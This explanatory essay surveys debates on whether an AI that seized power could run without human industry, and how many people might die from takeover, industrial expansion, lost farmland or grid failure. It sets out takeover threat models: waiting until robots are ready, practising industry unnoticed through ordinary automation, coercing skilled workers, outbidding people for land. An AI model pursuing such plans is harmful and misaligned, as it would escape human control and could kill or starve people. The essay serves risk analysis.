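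An AI's attempts to weaken human resistance, and most of its threats, would come during an open conflict. By then it would no longer be acting in secret, and the outcome would still be uncertain. Its main reason not to attack these systems may be that it needs them itself.

The fear that people will build a rival could outlast the struggle, but it should fade as the AI gets better at watching them. A war between AIs could start during the struggle, but it seems most dangerous just afterwards, when people can no longer protect their farms and power stations and the AIs have not yet settled who owns these. If one AI became secure against both people and other AIs, it would have none of these motives, though people could still starve if it took over the land they farmed.

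## Whether an AI could survive the loss of human industry

Today's AIs would not last long without people. They run on chips in data centres, which mostly take electricity from the same grids as homes and hospitals. People run and repair those grids and make the spare parts. An AI that wrecked human industry, or killed the people who keep it going, might also destroy itself. How much that would deter an AI depends on how long it could last without people and whether it could take over their work in that time.

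### The suicide argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has compared defeat by a very powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died in a world like ours, the AI would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to run the machinery that keeps it on.

Electricity would be the AI's most urgent problem. Power stations and power lines have many parts that can break, and each replacement comes from a factory with its own workers, suppliers and power supply. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the chips the AI would run on, last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, and only a few companies, in different parts of the world, can do each step. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten and learned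 on the job from other engineers, and organisations that tried to copy them have found it hard.

This argument is about killing everyone, but a smaller attack could do the AI similar harm. A famine could shut down an undamaged power station, because engineers who can't feed their children will stop coming to work. An AI with copies in many countries might survive the collapse of one country's grid but would struggle to survive the collapse of all of them.

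### Objections to the argument

A clever enough AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but thinks the AI couldn't be confident until it had tried, and that killing everyone first would mean risking its whole future on skills it had never used. Good robot hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have hands good enough to make chips and hardly any of them would know how. This seems a strong reason for an AI to wait, unless it expects people to shut it down first.

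An AI could also practise running industry before it attacked. AI Impacts replies that people would notice, since it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making chips or maintaining its own grid than whether it is lying about its goals. That is probably true but may not help much, because people are likely to ask AIs to do these things. Nobody would be alarmed to see robots practising in a chip factory if the factory's owner had paid for them. AI Impacts sees danger in asking an AI to show that it can recreate itself, but ordinary automation might let it acquire the same skills one factory at a time.

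The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to carry on until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the AI would need all the relevant people, in many countries and perhaps with very different politics. But it might not have to persuade them of anything unusual, since engineers already work for wages and many would probably keep doing so under new rulers, as Czech arms workers did under German occupation. Of the objections to the argument, this one most weakens the reassurance it offers, because an AI could take over first and deal with its dependence later. Until then, it would have to keep those workers alive and preserve the farms that feed them.

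Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that Yudkowsky's picture assumes an AI with long-term goals, and such an AI would usually need to survive to pursue them. Without long-term goals, it would have less use for the world's resources and so less reason to kill everyone. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might kill others and then itself, as people sometimes do, but worries about this less than about an AI killing for power. The reply works less well for an AI whose goal was to prevent something from ever happening, because it might not need to survive to achieve that.

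One reader complained that the post did not consider the problems from the position of an AI that wanted to solve them, and so missed obvious partial fixes and overstated the difficulties. Another, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already be extremely competent, and would be unlikely to overlook its need for electricity. If so, the suicide argument implies only that a competent AI would wait until it could manage without humans.

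An AI's dependence on people deters it only if it understands how much it depends on them. A third reader imagined an incompetent AI that plays the part of an evil one without thinking through the consequences. It seizes enough computers, communications and power to do terrible damage. When it later needs maintenance, the people who could do it are gone and the phones don't work. The AI then fails too, but only after it has killed people.

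### A few robots and a solar panel

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives two answers to the suicide argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). In the slower one, an AI manoeuvres its way into power, the world builds more and more chips and robots over a few decades, and people die out only after that. Byrnes himself believes that an AI could kill everyone after very little preparation and then work its way back to running the world.

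This belief goes with Byrnes's prediction that somebody will discover a kind of AI quite different from today's language models, able to match a person while running on something like one gaming graphics card. By then, the world might already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such AIs. They would be an enormous workforce from the first day, but very few of them could do physical work directly.

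A commenter on the essay thought Byrnes was ignoring logistics. The commenter wrote that robots and chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The commenter argued that the AIs might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have fewer resources in easy reach and far less computing than civilisation has now.

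Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots can find more chips and panels to run more AIs, and can build more robots from scavenged parts. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months. Solar panels can work for thirty years and graphics cards reportedly for decades, especially if kept cool and free of dust. Many houses have a usable chip, and if one robot breaks, another can repair it. Learning to make new chips would take a long time, but the AI would be in no hurry.

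Byrnes also doubts that an AI would need to copy the whole chip industry. People have designed that industry to make chips cheaply, and an AI with no competitors could use slower methods that are much easier to set up. It might fill warehouses with slow machines that no company would pay for.

The reader answered that generators would break down and the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without power after two weeks at most. Byrnes pointed out that the solar panel was in the story so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a resourceful electrical engineer could fix that with ordinary parts, so an AI as clever as von Neumann ought to manage it. The reader had missed the assumption that the AI had its own solar power, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

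The two were therefore arguing about different AIs, and neither had much evidence. The two-week figure came from answers on internet forums, and nobody has tried to rebuild an industry with two robots. Each robot made from scrap might also be a little clumsier than the ones that made it, so the robots could grow in number while their work got worse. They would need to reverse that decline to build chip factories.

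The reader's other doubt, about computing, looks more serious for AIs like today's. If running an AI as capable as a person takes hundreds of chips with fast connections between them, a single chip from a home computer would not be enough. The AI would need a working data centre with cooling, and far more power than one solar panel supplies.

### Power, chips and time

A simple rule captures much of this disagreement. Suppose that without people, the AI's power would last for time *P* and its chips for time *C*, and that rebuilding enough industry to replace both would take time *R*. The AI survives only if *R* is shorter than both *P* and *C*. The numbers below are illustrative, but the two-week figure comes from the exchange under Byrnes's essay, and the six-year figure is the middle of AI Impacts' range for chips.

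| The AI's situation | Power lasts | Chips last | Rebuilding takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on the public grid | 2 weeks | 6 years | 3 years | Fails after 2 weeks |
| Public grid, longer-lasting chips | 2 weeks | 20 years | 3 years | Fails after 2 weeks |
| Public grid, faster rebuilding | 2 weeks | 6 years | 1 year | Fails after 2 weeks |
| Own generators and a year's fuel | 1 year | 6 years | 3 years | Fails after 1 year |
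| Own solar panels | 25 years | 6 years | 3 years | Survives |
| Own solar panels, slower rebuilding | 25 years | 6 years | 10 years | Fails after 6 years |
| Own solar panels, slower rebuilding, longer-lasting chips | 25 years | 20 years | 10 years | Survives |

An AI on the public grid fails after two weeks whatever chips it has, even if it can rebuild three times as fast. Giving it solar panels changes the outcome. Chips matter only when the power is already safe and rebuilding is slow, so the reader and Byrnes could reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing much about robots.

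The rule is a bit too strict because it treats rebuilding as one job. An AI that got a few power stations working again within the fortnight would then have years to learn to make chips. To restart the stations and keep them running, it would need robots already on site, and more robots at the mines, pipelines and railways to keep fuel arriving.

Solar power avoids the fuel problem but takes a lot of space. If one chip and its cooling use a kilowatt, and panels produce on average a fifth of their maximum output, each chip would need about five kilowatts of panels, which is roughly what fits on the roof of a house. The AI could store power for the night in car batteries, or stop when it got dark. But a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 100,000 roofs' worth of panels, all wired to one place. An AI that can run on single chips would find power fairly easily, but one that needs a large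 data centre would have to build a solar farm before it attacked.

Chips would also fail gradually. If 15% of them failed each year, 38% would still work after six years. An AI that needed only a tenth of its original chips could last about fourteen years, and unused spares might last longer than that. The five to seven years in AI Impacts' post and the decades in Byrnes's reply may both be right, since data centres run their chips hard and have commercial reasons to replace them early.

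The length of *R* depends heavily on how many robots the AI has to start with. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how fast AI could expand industry, estimates that fully automated factories using current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Suppose an AI needs ten million robots to keep power and chip production going. If its robots doubled every year, reaching that number would take a little over three years from one million robots, about ten years from 10,000, and about twenty years from ten. The estimate assumes working factories with AI doing all the thinking, so robots picking through abandoned cities would probably be slower. An AI planning to outlive people would therefore do much better to build up its robots while people were still running everything else.

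### Robots before the attack

Turchin's central argument in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* is that an AI would need robots that can run industry by themselves to rule a world without people. Without any robots, it could still kill everybody and itself, or rule the world by making people work for it.

Many stories about extinction solve this problem with nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves. In them, the AI secretly builds its new industry in a few weeks and no longer needs power stations or data centres. Turchin thinks much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from people finding both superintelligence and nanotechnology unlikely, and the combination even less likely. Turchin therefore asks whether an AI could solve the problem without either.

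In that version the AI takes power in one country, ruling through people, then builds a large robot industry there and attacks the rest of the world only when the industry can support it. Turchin expects chip factories to be the main difficulty and guesses that construction might take about a year. Some robots would be humanoid, mainly to operate machines designed for people. The industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the whole world economy, with enough hidden data centres to survive retaliation. All of this would be hard to conceal, and the country would be most exposed to attack during construction.

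A year looks optimistic. Even if the AI began with a country that had a tenth of the world's industry, and that industry doubled every year, it would take more than three years to match the world's present output. Other governments would have that time to become suspicious of the factories. Turchin recognises that if those governments had their own AIs, the AIs might be taking over countries too. The scenario is still useful because it shows that an AI without nanotechnology would probably have to go through a long, visible and vulnerable stage.

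*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has the same order of events. Its misaligned AI gets people to provide much of the infrastructure it needs, as Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR notes in a post discussed below. According to *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on such scenarios, the AI kills people at the end, using a biological weapon that leaves almost nobody alive and drones that hunt down the rest. The AI doesn't need to destroy power stations or factories, because by the end it is using them itself.

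In the Terminator films, the AI Skynet starts a nuclear war that would wreck most of the world's chip production before it has enough robots to replace what it has lost. This is roughly the mistake described in the suicide argument. Anyone who proposes that an AI would begin by destroying industry has to explain how it would survive afterwards. If the AI spends years building robots first, they have to explain why nobody stops it.

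### What counts as self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in so many ways that some say it already exists. The milestone is a set of AIs, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

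To keep running without human industry, AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they run on. To grow, they might begin by making their programs more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Those gains would eventually run out, and they would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips, and build data centers and power stations. They would also need new materials when the old ones became scarce, ways to cope with their own pollution, and protection against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

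Cotra's definition also counts only what is already in place. An AI might be able to run power stations, but if people had never given it the robots to do so, it might not survive their deaths. She sees this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can once AIs are good enough. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back by more than a couple of years.

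Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten, by about the start of 2036. If AIs killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, they would not survive either. But she also thinks AIs might take over the world and hold it securely while still relying on people for important physical work. A lack of self-sufficient AI is therefore some protection against extinction but much less against disempowerment, and she warns against waiting until self-sufficient AI exists to put safety measures in place.

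### Ten years or fifty

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Cotra's forecast is far too short. He and Cotra debated it with the editor Clara Collier in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

People disagree about whether robots are held back more by their hardware or their software. As Cotra understands it, manufacturers are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. She suspects software is the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she's right, better AI could suddenly make many existing machines useful.

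Lee points to the human hand, which has a huge number of touch sensors, can make very precise movements and bends in many different ways. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, which makes it harder for a robot than dancing. Collier cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that we may not have sensors that can record what a hand feels, and so may have no suitable data to train an AI on. However, self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for having worse eyes than ours, and similar substitutes might work for robot hands.

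Cotra suggests asking whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. Lee's doubts would look much stronger if nobody could build one at that price. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

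Repair worries Lee at least as much. A prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger by itself. Lee compares robots to aeroplanes, which outdo birds in many ways, though we are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Matching the human body might take a quite different technology that needs decades to develop. Cotra thinks very capable AIs might develop such a technology, in the form of tiny machines modelled on living cells, and become self-sufficient with it sooner than they could with ordinary robots.

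Lee's favourite evidence is the slow spread of small wheeled delivery robots made by the company Starship. Six years earlier, he had watched them deliver lunches at a university and written that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. They worked well, and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin profits slowed them down. Waymo's driverless taxis work too, but it will take years before most taxis are driverless.

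These cases are good evidence about machines that must be profitable on each street or for each customer they serve. They seem a weaker guide to chip factories, which are few, very profitable and unable to meet demand. They are a better guide to everything else an AI would need, such as mines, power lines and railways, where the work is spread out and companies may see little profit in replacing the last few workers.

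An AI that outlived humanity would need reliable robots, because every repair would take another robot away from its work. Whether a robot was cheaper than a person would no longer matter, because there would be no people to hire. Cost matters mostly before then, when it determines how many robots companies build.

If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about ten million after ten years. The total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, which is almost the same rate of growth. Cotra talks of needing millions of robots, which this growth would provide within ten years. Lee and Cotra disagree less about how fast production can grow than about how many robots an AI would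 need and whether today's models are good enough for this growth to begin.

These totals depend heavily on how long the robots last. In the tenth year the factories would make about five million robots. About five million would be working at any one time if each lasted only a year, but around 430,000 if each lasted a month, and many of those would be repairing the others.

Their other big disagreement is over unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the settings a particular machine needs. AI Impacts made much the same point about an AI.

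Cotra replies that companies will probably train AIs on this kind of knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese engineer's work would be profitable. Cotra adds that AIs may get good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Collier asked about the thousands of less glamorous industries upstream, where nobody has much incentive to train an AI for each task, and Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover most of them. But trial and error takes time, and an AI whose power lasted two weeks wouldn't have much. An AI would do far better to learn before it lost its human workers.

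Progress in robotics over the next few years could narrow the gap between Lee's and Cotra's views. Lee said he would change his mind if humanoid robots became much more numerous, cheap and easy to repair over the next two or three years, even if they weren't especially good. Cotra would expect the robot path to take longer if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if automation didn't take over more of the steps in making chips and electricity.

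### How many people would an AI still need?

An AI that couldn't quite survive without people might need very few of them. Cotra describes an AI population served by millions of robots and a thousand unskilled workers, who wear head cameras and get instructions through earpieces. The AIs would supply all the expertise, and the workers would do the odd jobs that robots couldn't.

Lee thinks something of this sort could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, if people would put up with it, but it would take tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand. Robots may do 99% of a job and still need someone on site for the rest, and the sites are all over the world. If an AI needs metal from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. He is unsure of the exact number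 of workers but doesn't believe it could be in the thousands.

Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to keep running, and wants researchers to map those people's jobs and track how quickly the number falls. A misaligned AI that needed a million workers in many countries would struggle to coerce them or keep them quiet, but one that needed only a thousand might find enough frightened or willing people to keep it running.

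The number of people an AI depends on also affects how much of human industry it could lose. As long as it depends on tens of millions of specialists, it needs most of the economy that feeds, houses and trains them. If it needed only ten thousand people, it could feed them from about 2,000 hectares, at the world average of a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. It would still need power stations, mines and chip factories, but it could let most of the world's farms fail.

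## Losing food and industry without an attack

An AI with enough robots to run its own industry could cause people to starve without attacking their food supply. It might take over farmland for its own use, or burn the natural gas that now goes into fertiliser. Power stations could run better than ever while people went hungry, because they would be supplying the AI's industry instead of people.

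### When farmland is worth more to machines

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe such a scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. AI takes over business correspondence, and then humanoid robots become common helpers at home and at work. Many people see their robots as friends, and a growing number of countries give robots legal rights. By 2030 robots are joining the workforce as legal persons. Soon they do nearly all the work and most of the buying, so more and more industries exist to serve robots. In one region after another, covering fields with solar panels and machinery pays better than farming them. Food runs short, and within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining people have died of hunger, pollution or other side effects.

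Nobody in the story sets out to wipe out humanity, although the robots kill people who rise up against them. The robots gain power legally, so this is not a takeover by the usual definition. A takeover could lead to the same famine, however. Critch and Tsimerman present the story as something to avoid and give no probability for it.

Farming could easily lose land to solar power. Suppose a hectare earns $700 a year growing wheat and would earn $30,000 under solar panels. Today a gap like that doesn't threaten the food supply, because the world needs only so much electricity and every extra panel makes it cheaper. Hungry people would also pay more for bread, which would make wheat worth growing again. But in this scenario the machines buy all the electricity anyone can generate, and most people have no wages. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, so each person would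 have to pay about $6,000 a year to outbid the machines for the land that feeds them. People who owned land or shares in robot companies might be able to pay that.

A government could stop this by protecting farmland or by taxing the robots and using the money to feed people. Critch and Tsimerman's story therefore depends on people losing their political power as well as their jobs, which happens once robots outnumber human voters. After a takeover, people would have no government to protect them in this way.

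### What an indifferent AI would use

An AI that had already taken over wouldn't need to outbid anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill everyone by using up what they live on. Plants and animals contain energy that it could burn to get things done faster. The Sun has vastly more, but the AI would take the energy in living things too, as long as that came to more than the energy spent collecting it. And if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere, Earth would freeze.

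The idea of an AI burning living things for energy seems the weakest part of this argument. Soares himself estimates, from memory, that burning everything living on a square metre would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That energy could be released only once, so the land itself, which gets sunlight every day, would be worth far more to an AI.

Heat from industry might ruin harvests before an AI needed the land. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's essay that he thinks damage to the climate from rapid industrial growth is a much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. People now use roughly 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, with the extra coming from nuclear fusion or from power beamed down from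 space, the waste heat would equal about 1% of the absorbed sunlight after six years. That would warm the planet nearly as strongly as everything people have done to the climate so far. By the thirteenth year, the waste heat would exceed the absorbed sunlight. Crops would fail long before that, even without an attack on farms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by MIRI, argues that an AI wouldn't leave Earth alone just because it could do so at little loss, as people often suggest given the size of the solar system. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its collectors for Earth would lose less than a billionth of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to send it. An AI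 that wanted people to live wouldn't need a big solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion of us need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

This reasoning seems right for an AI that doesn't care about people at all. The main disagreement is over how likely such an AI is. Soares mostly leaves that question aside, saying only that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully safe.

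### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on deaths from takeover, agrees that a completely indifferent AI with no outside reason to spare people would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he thinks an AI would more likely than not have some reason to spare them. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and extinction is around 25% likely. The first figure is an average over all possible outcomes, so half of humanity dying isn't necessarily the most likely one.

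Greenblatt counts some things as death that other people might not, such as an AI changing someone's mind so drastically, without consent, that they became a very different person. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. His estimates by cause are:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Share of people expected to die |
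|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself | no figure | 5% | 25% |
| Active hostility | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| All causes | no figure | about 25% | about 50% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Allowing for that, the three chances of extinction add up to a little over 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die from all causes combined, which adds about 26%. The expected share of people who die is therefore 25% plus 26%, or roughly half.

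Industrial expansion is the largest item, and Greenblatt reaches its 30% in a similar way. Extinction accounts for 15 points, cases where a large share of people die but some survive add about 7, and cases with smaller losses add about 7 more.

These figures rest on a guess about the AI's motives. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a small reason would be enough. Multiplying the two gives 68%, which he raises a little because some AIs might care about people a great deal and others might not want to expand quickly.

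### The cost of sparing people

Even a small reason to spare people might be enough, because sparing them would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, according to Greenblatt. A delay matters to an AI that wants to spread through space because the universe is expanding, and each year some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. The galaxies lost in a month would be well under a billionth of everything the AI could eventually have.

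In the discussion under the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes how an AI might keep people alive. It would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then move everyone into them and continue expanding. Keeping Earth itself habitable would probably delay the AI by less than a year, which is still only about a billionth of the total.

Christiano uses money to illustrate how small a share of its resources an AI would need to save people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on things like protecting the environment or honouring gods that few of their members believe in. If an AI's motives were as mixed as ours, it might save people as an afterthought.

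People who survived the takeover in shelters might live poorly. They would have no farms or industry to rebuild with, and the AI would control every meal. A month may be too short to move eight billion people, since it would mean moving about 270 million a day. An AI with industry on that scale might manage it, though, and it could start before it needed to pause anything.

Greenblatt gives two reasons why an AI might care enough to do this. It might have picked up some concern for people in training, or someone else might reward it for doing so. The reward could come from aliens it meets later who would have liked humans to survive, or from a distant civilisation that it can never contact but whose choices it tries to predict, which philosophers call acausal trade. In the comments, Greenblatt puts the first reason at 35% and the second at 75%, provided the AI takes such trade seriously and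 nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to the essay's 85%.

The estimate therefore depends mostly on the trade argument. If that argument failed, the chance that an AI both cared and cared enough would drop from 68% to 28%. Many lives would thus depend on a kind of trade that nobody has ever observed. A reader who accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10–15%, which would lower the 68% to 12% at most.

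Another reader objected that an AI with slight concern for people might not spend even a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of what an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly preferred to have people around might still prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant a willingness to give up that billionth, however much it turned out to be. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

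Greenblatt's answer makes sense if an AI cares how it treats those already there, but if it cares only about how the universe ends up, the reader is probably right. Training on human writing might push AIs towards caring how they treat them, but nobody knows whether that would last in a system far more capable than today's.

### When slight concern is not enough

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI might have some concern for people and still let them die.

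An impatient AI would lose much more from a delay. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.08% of what it wanted by waiting a month, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth. To accept that loss for people's sake, it would have to care about them almost as much as the AIs that Greenblatt counts as having a large motivation to keep them alive. By human standards 1% a year is quite patient, so this exception could easily be bigger than it looks, even if impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover.

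AIs racing one another might also be unable to afford even a month's delay, unless they trusted one another to pause together.

The last possibility is that the AI simply neglects humanity. People and organisations often fail to do small, easy things unrelated to their main work, even things they would say they cared about. A construction company might prefer not to destroy a rare beetle's last habitat and still never check whether the beetle lives on the site. Greenblatt finds it plausible but unlikely that an AI would forget humanity in this way, since an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better able to handle minor matters. But the AI would have to remember humanity before the harvests failed, and it might be expanding very fast.

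### Few deaths or almost everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think Greenblatt is far too hopeful. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", most probably by consuming Earth for resources. They don't claim to be certain, and they compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just save them. They give no probability there, and they are confident mainly because they think an AI is very unlikely to care about people in the right way by accident.

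John Clark Levin objects to the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects either relatively few deaths or something close to extinction, largely because people facing a threat such as boiling oceans would resist desperately. They would either stop the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die by accident while the rest lived on, the AI would have to disempower everyone almost at once. It would also have to care enough about people to do that without killing them, but too little to mind billions of deaths afterwards.

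Levin adds that defences tend to fail suddenly. In a pandemic, hospitals keep the death rate down until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from massacre only until it is defeated. He also compares the outcomes to plane crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill only some of the people on board.

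The plane crash seems a poor analogy for famine. Everyone on a plane hits the ground together, but a famine usually kills the poorest first and spares people who have land, savings or a friendly government. If an AI took a third of the world's farmland and then stopped, many people would probably die and many would survive. Levin's argument works better if the AI never stops, because each field it took would leave the survivors weaker. It also works better if people can still fight, because resistance to an AI that already had effectively all power might be too feeble to be worth punishing.

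Levin also doubts that an AI would coolly weigh human lives against distant galaxies. When today's AIs defy people, he says, it is usually because they have slipped into a hallucination or a malicious persona, and a more powerful AI might do something similar. If so, knowing that it would give up little by sparing people and gain little by killing them would not help much in predicting what it would do.

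His own forecast, which includes futures with no takeover, gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny remnant survives in something like a zoo. He gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He calculates that about 89% of people would die in a takeover. That figure is almost exactly right if every takeover leads to one of the first two outcomes and the second kills half of all people on average. It therefore appears to leave out takeovers in which nearly everyone survives, which Greenblatt considers quite likely.

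### How much the numbers are worth

No one has measured these probabilities. Some inputs are based on physics, such as how much sunlight Earth receives and, more loosely, how many galaxies a delay would put out of reach. The chance that an AI would care about people, or that aliens would reward it for doing so, is pure judgement. Multiplying such guesses helps show where people disagree, but the result is no more reliable than the guesses.

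Greenblatt calls his essay "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and his estimates have changed considerably. In an earlier exchange under Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, said shortly afterwards that it felt more like a third, and later cut it to about 20%. His own essay put the chance of industrial expansion killing a large share of people at around 25%. After publishing it, he became more pessimistic, giving perhaps a 35% chance that the expansion would kill more than half of people and perhaps a 25% chance of something like extinction. Much of that last change came from uncertainty over what should count as extinction.

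One reader wondered whether people should at some point admit they don't know enough to give a number. Greenblatt thinks it shouldn't change anyone's plans much whether 25% or 90% of people would die, since humanity would lose control of its future either way. That may be true for someone who cares mostly about the next billion years. But as another reader wrote under Soares's essay, most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies.

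## What happens when electricity, industry or food supply fails

An AI that took the world's electricity for its own factories would leave people with much the same problem as one that attacked the grid. People would lose power, and over the following days and months they would run short of the fuel, water and food that depend on it. The cause of the failure would matter most when people tried to repair it.

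In an October 2026 article for The Conversation, Joshua Pearce, a professor at Western University in Canada, imagines rogue AI agents bringing down power grids. Superinteressante published the article in Portuguese as *Oito maneiras de nos alimentarmos se uma IA destruir a agricultura moderna*. Pearce expects farm machinery to stop first, then confined livestock to die and fresh food to spoil, and finally harvests to shrink for lack of irrigation and fertiliser. *What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 report for the German parliament by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, describes the early stages much more fully. It examines a power failure that lasts at least two weeks and affects several German states.

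### The first week

In the German scenario, trains stop at once and cars jam at junctions where the traffic lights have failed. Landline phones go dead. Mobile networks overload within minutes, and their masts have backup power for only a short time. Petrol stations can't pump fuel, so most private cars are off the roads after the first day.

Fuel shortage does the most damage because most backup systems burn fuel. Germany requires emergency generators in large animal sheds, but their fuel generally runs out after about 24 hours. Without ventilation, pigs and chickens kept by the thousand can die within hours.

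In a blackout, most German waterworks can keep supplying water for only a few hours, using stored water and backup power. After that, water reaches only places it can flow to downhill. Toilets stop flushing, sewers begin to block, and firefighters run short of water just as people start cooking and lighting their homes with open flames. Germany has 5,200 emergency wells. Florian Jehn writes in *The consequences of large scale blackouts* that they could supply about 15 litres per person per day, roughly a tenth of normal use. Jehn has a doctorate in hydrology and had lived in Germany for 34 years without hearing of the wells.

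An unopened refrigerator keeps food cold for about four hours, according to US government advice quoted by Salon (2024) after a long power cut in Texas. Supermarket warehouses hold far more food than home kitchens, but most of it is chilled or frozen, and only a few warehouses can run for more than two days without outside power. Petermann and colleagues expect shops to sell out within a few days. Germany also keeps a government grain reserve, but someone has to find lorries and fuel to move the grain, turn it into meals, and tell people where to go when the phones don't work. People could therefore go hungry early on, even in a region with plenty of food.

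Paying for food becomes difficult too. Card payments and cash machines stop immediately, and many banks close after a few days. Transfers between banks continue because the banks' computers have good backup power. Companies therefore keep paying their bills automatically but take no money from customers, and some run short of cash by the end of the week.

Hospitals with generators become the last places offering medical care, and they fill up with patients from closed nursing homes and dialysis centres. Insulin and other medicines run low. Petermann and colleagues expect medical care to break down by the end of the first week at the latest unless outside help arrives. Very large numbers of people would then die or suffer lasting harm, though few of the deaths would be from hunger.

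The report becomes less reliable after that. Its conclusions come from experts' judgement rather than a model, and Jehn notes that Petermann and colleagues themselves thought predictions beyond a week were mostly impossible.

### From the first week to the next harvest

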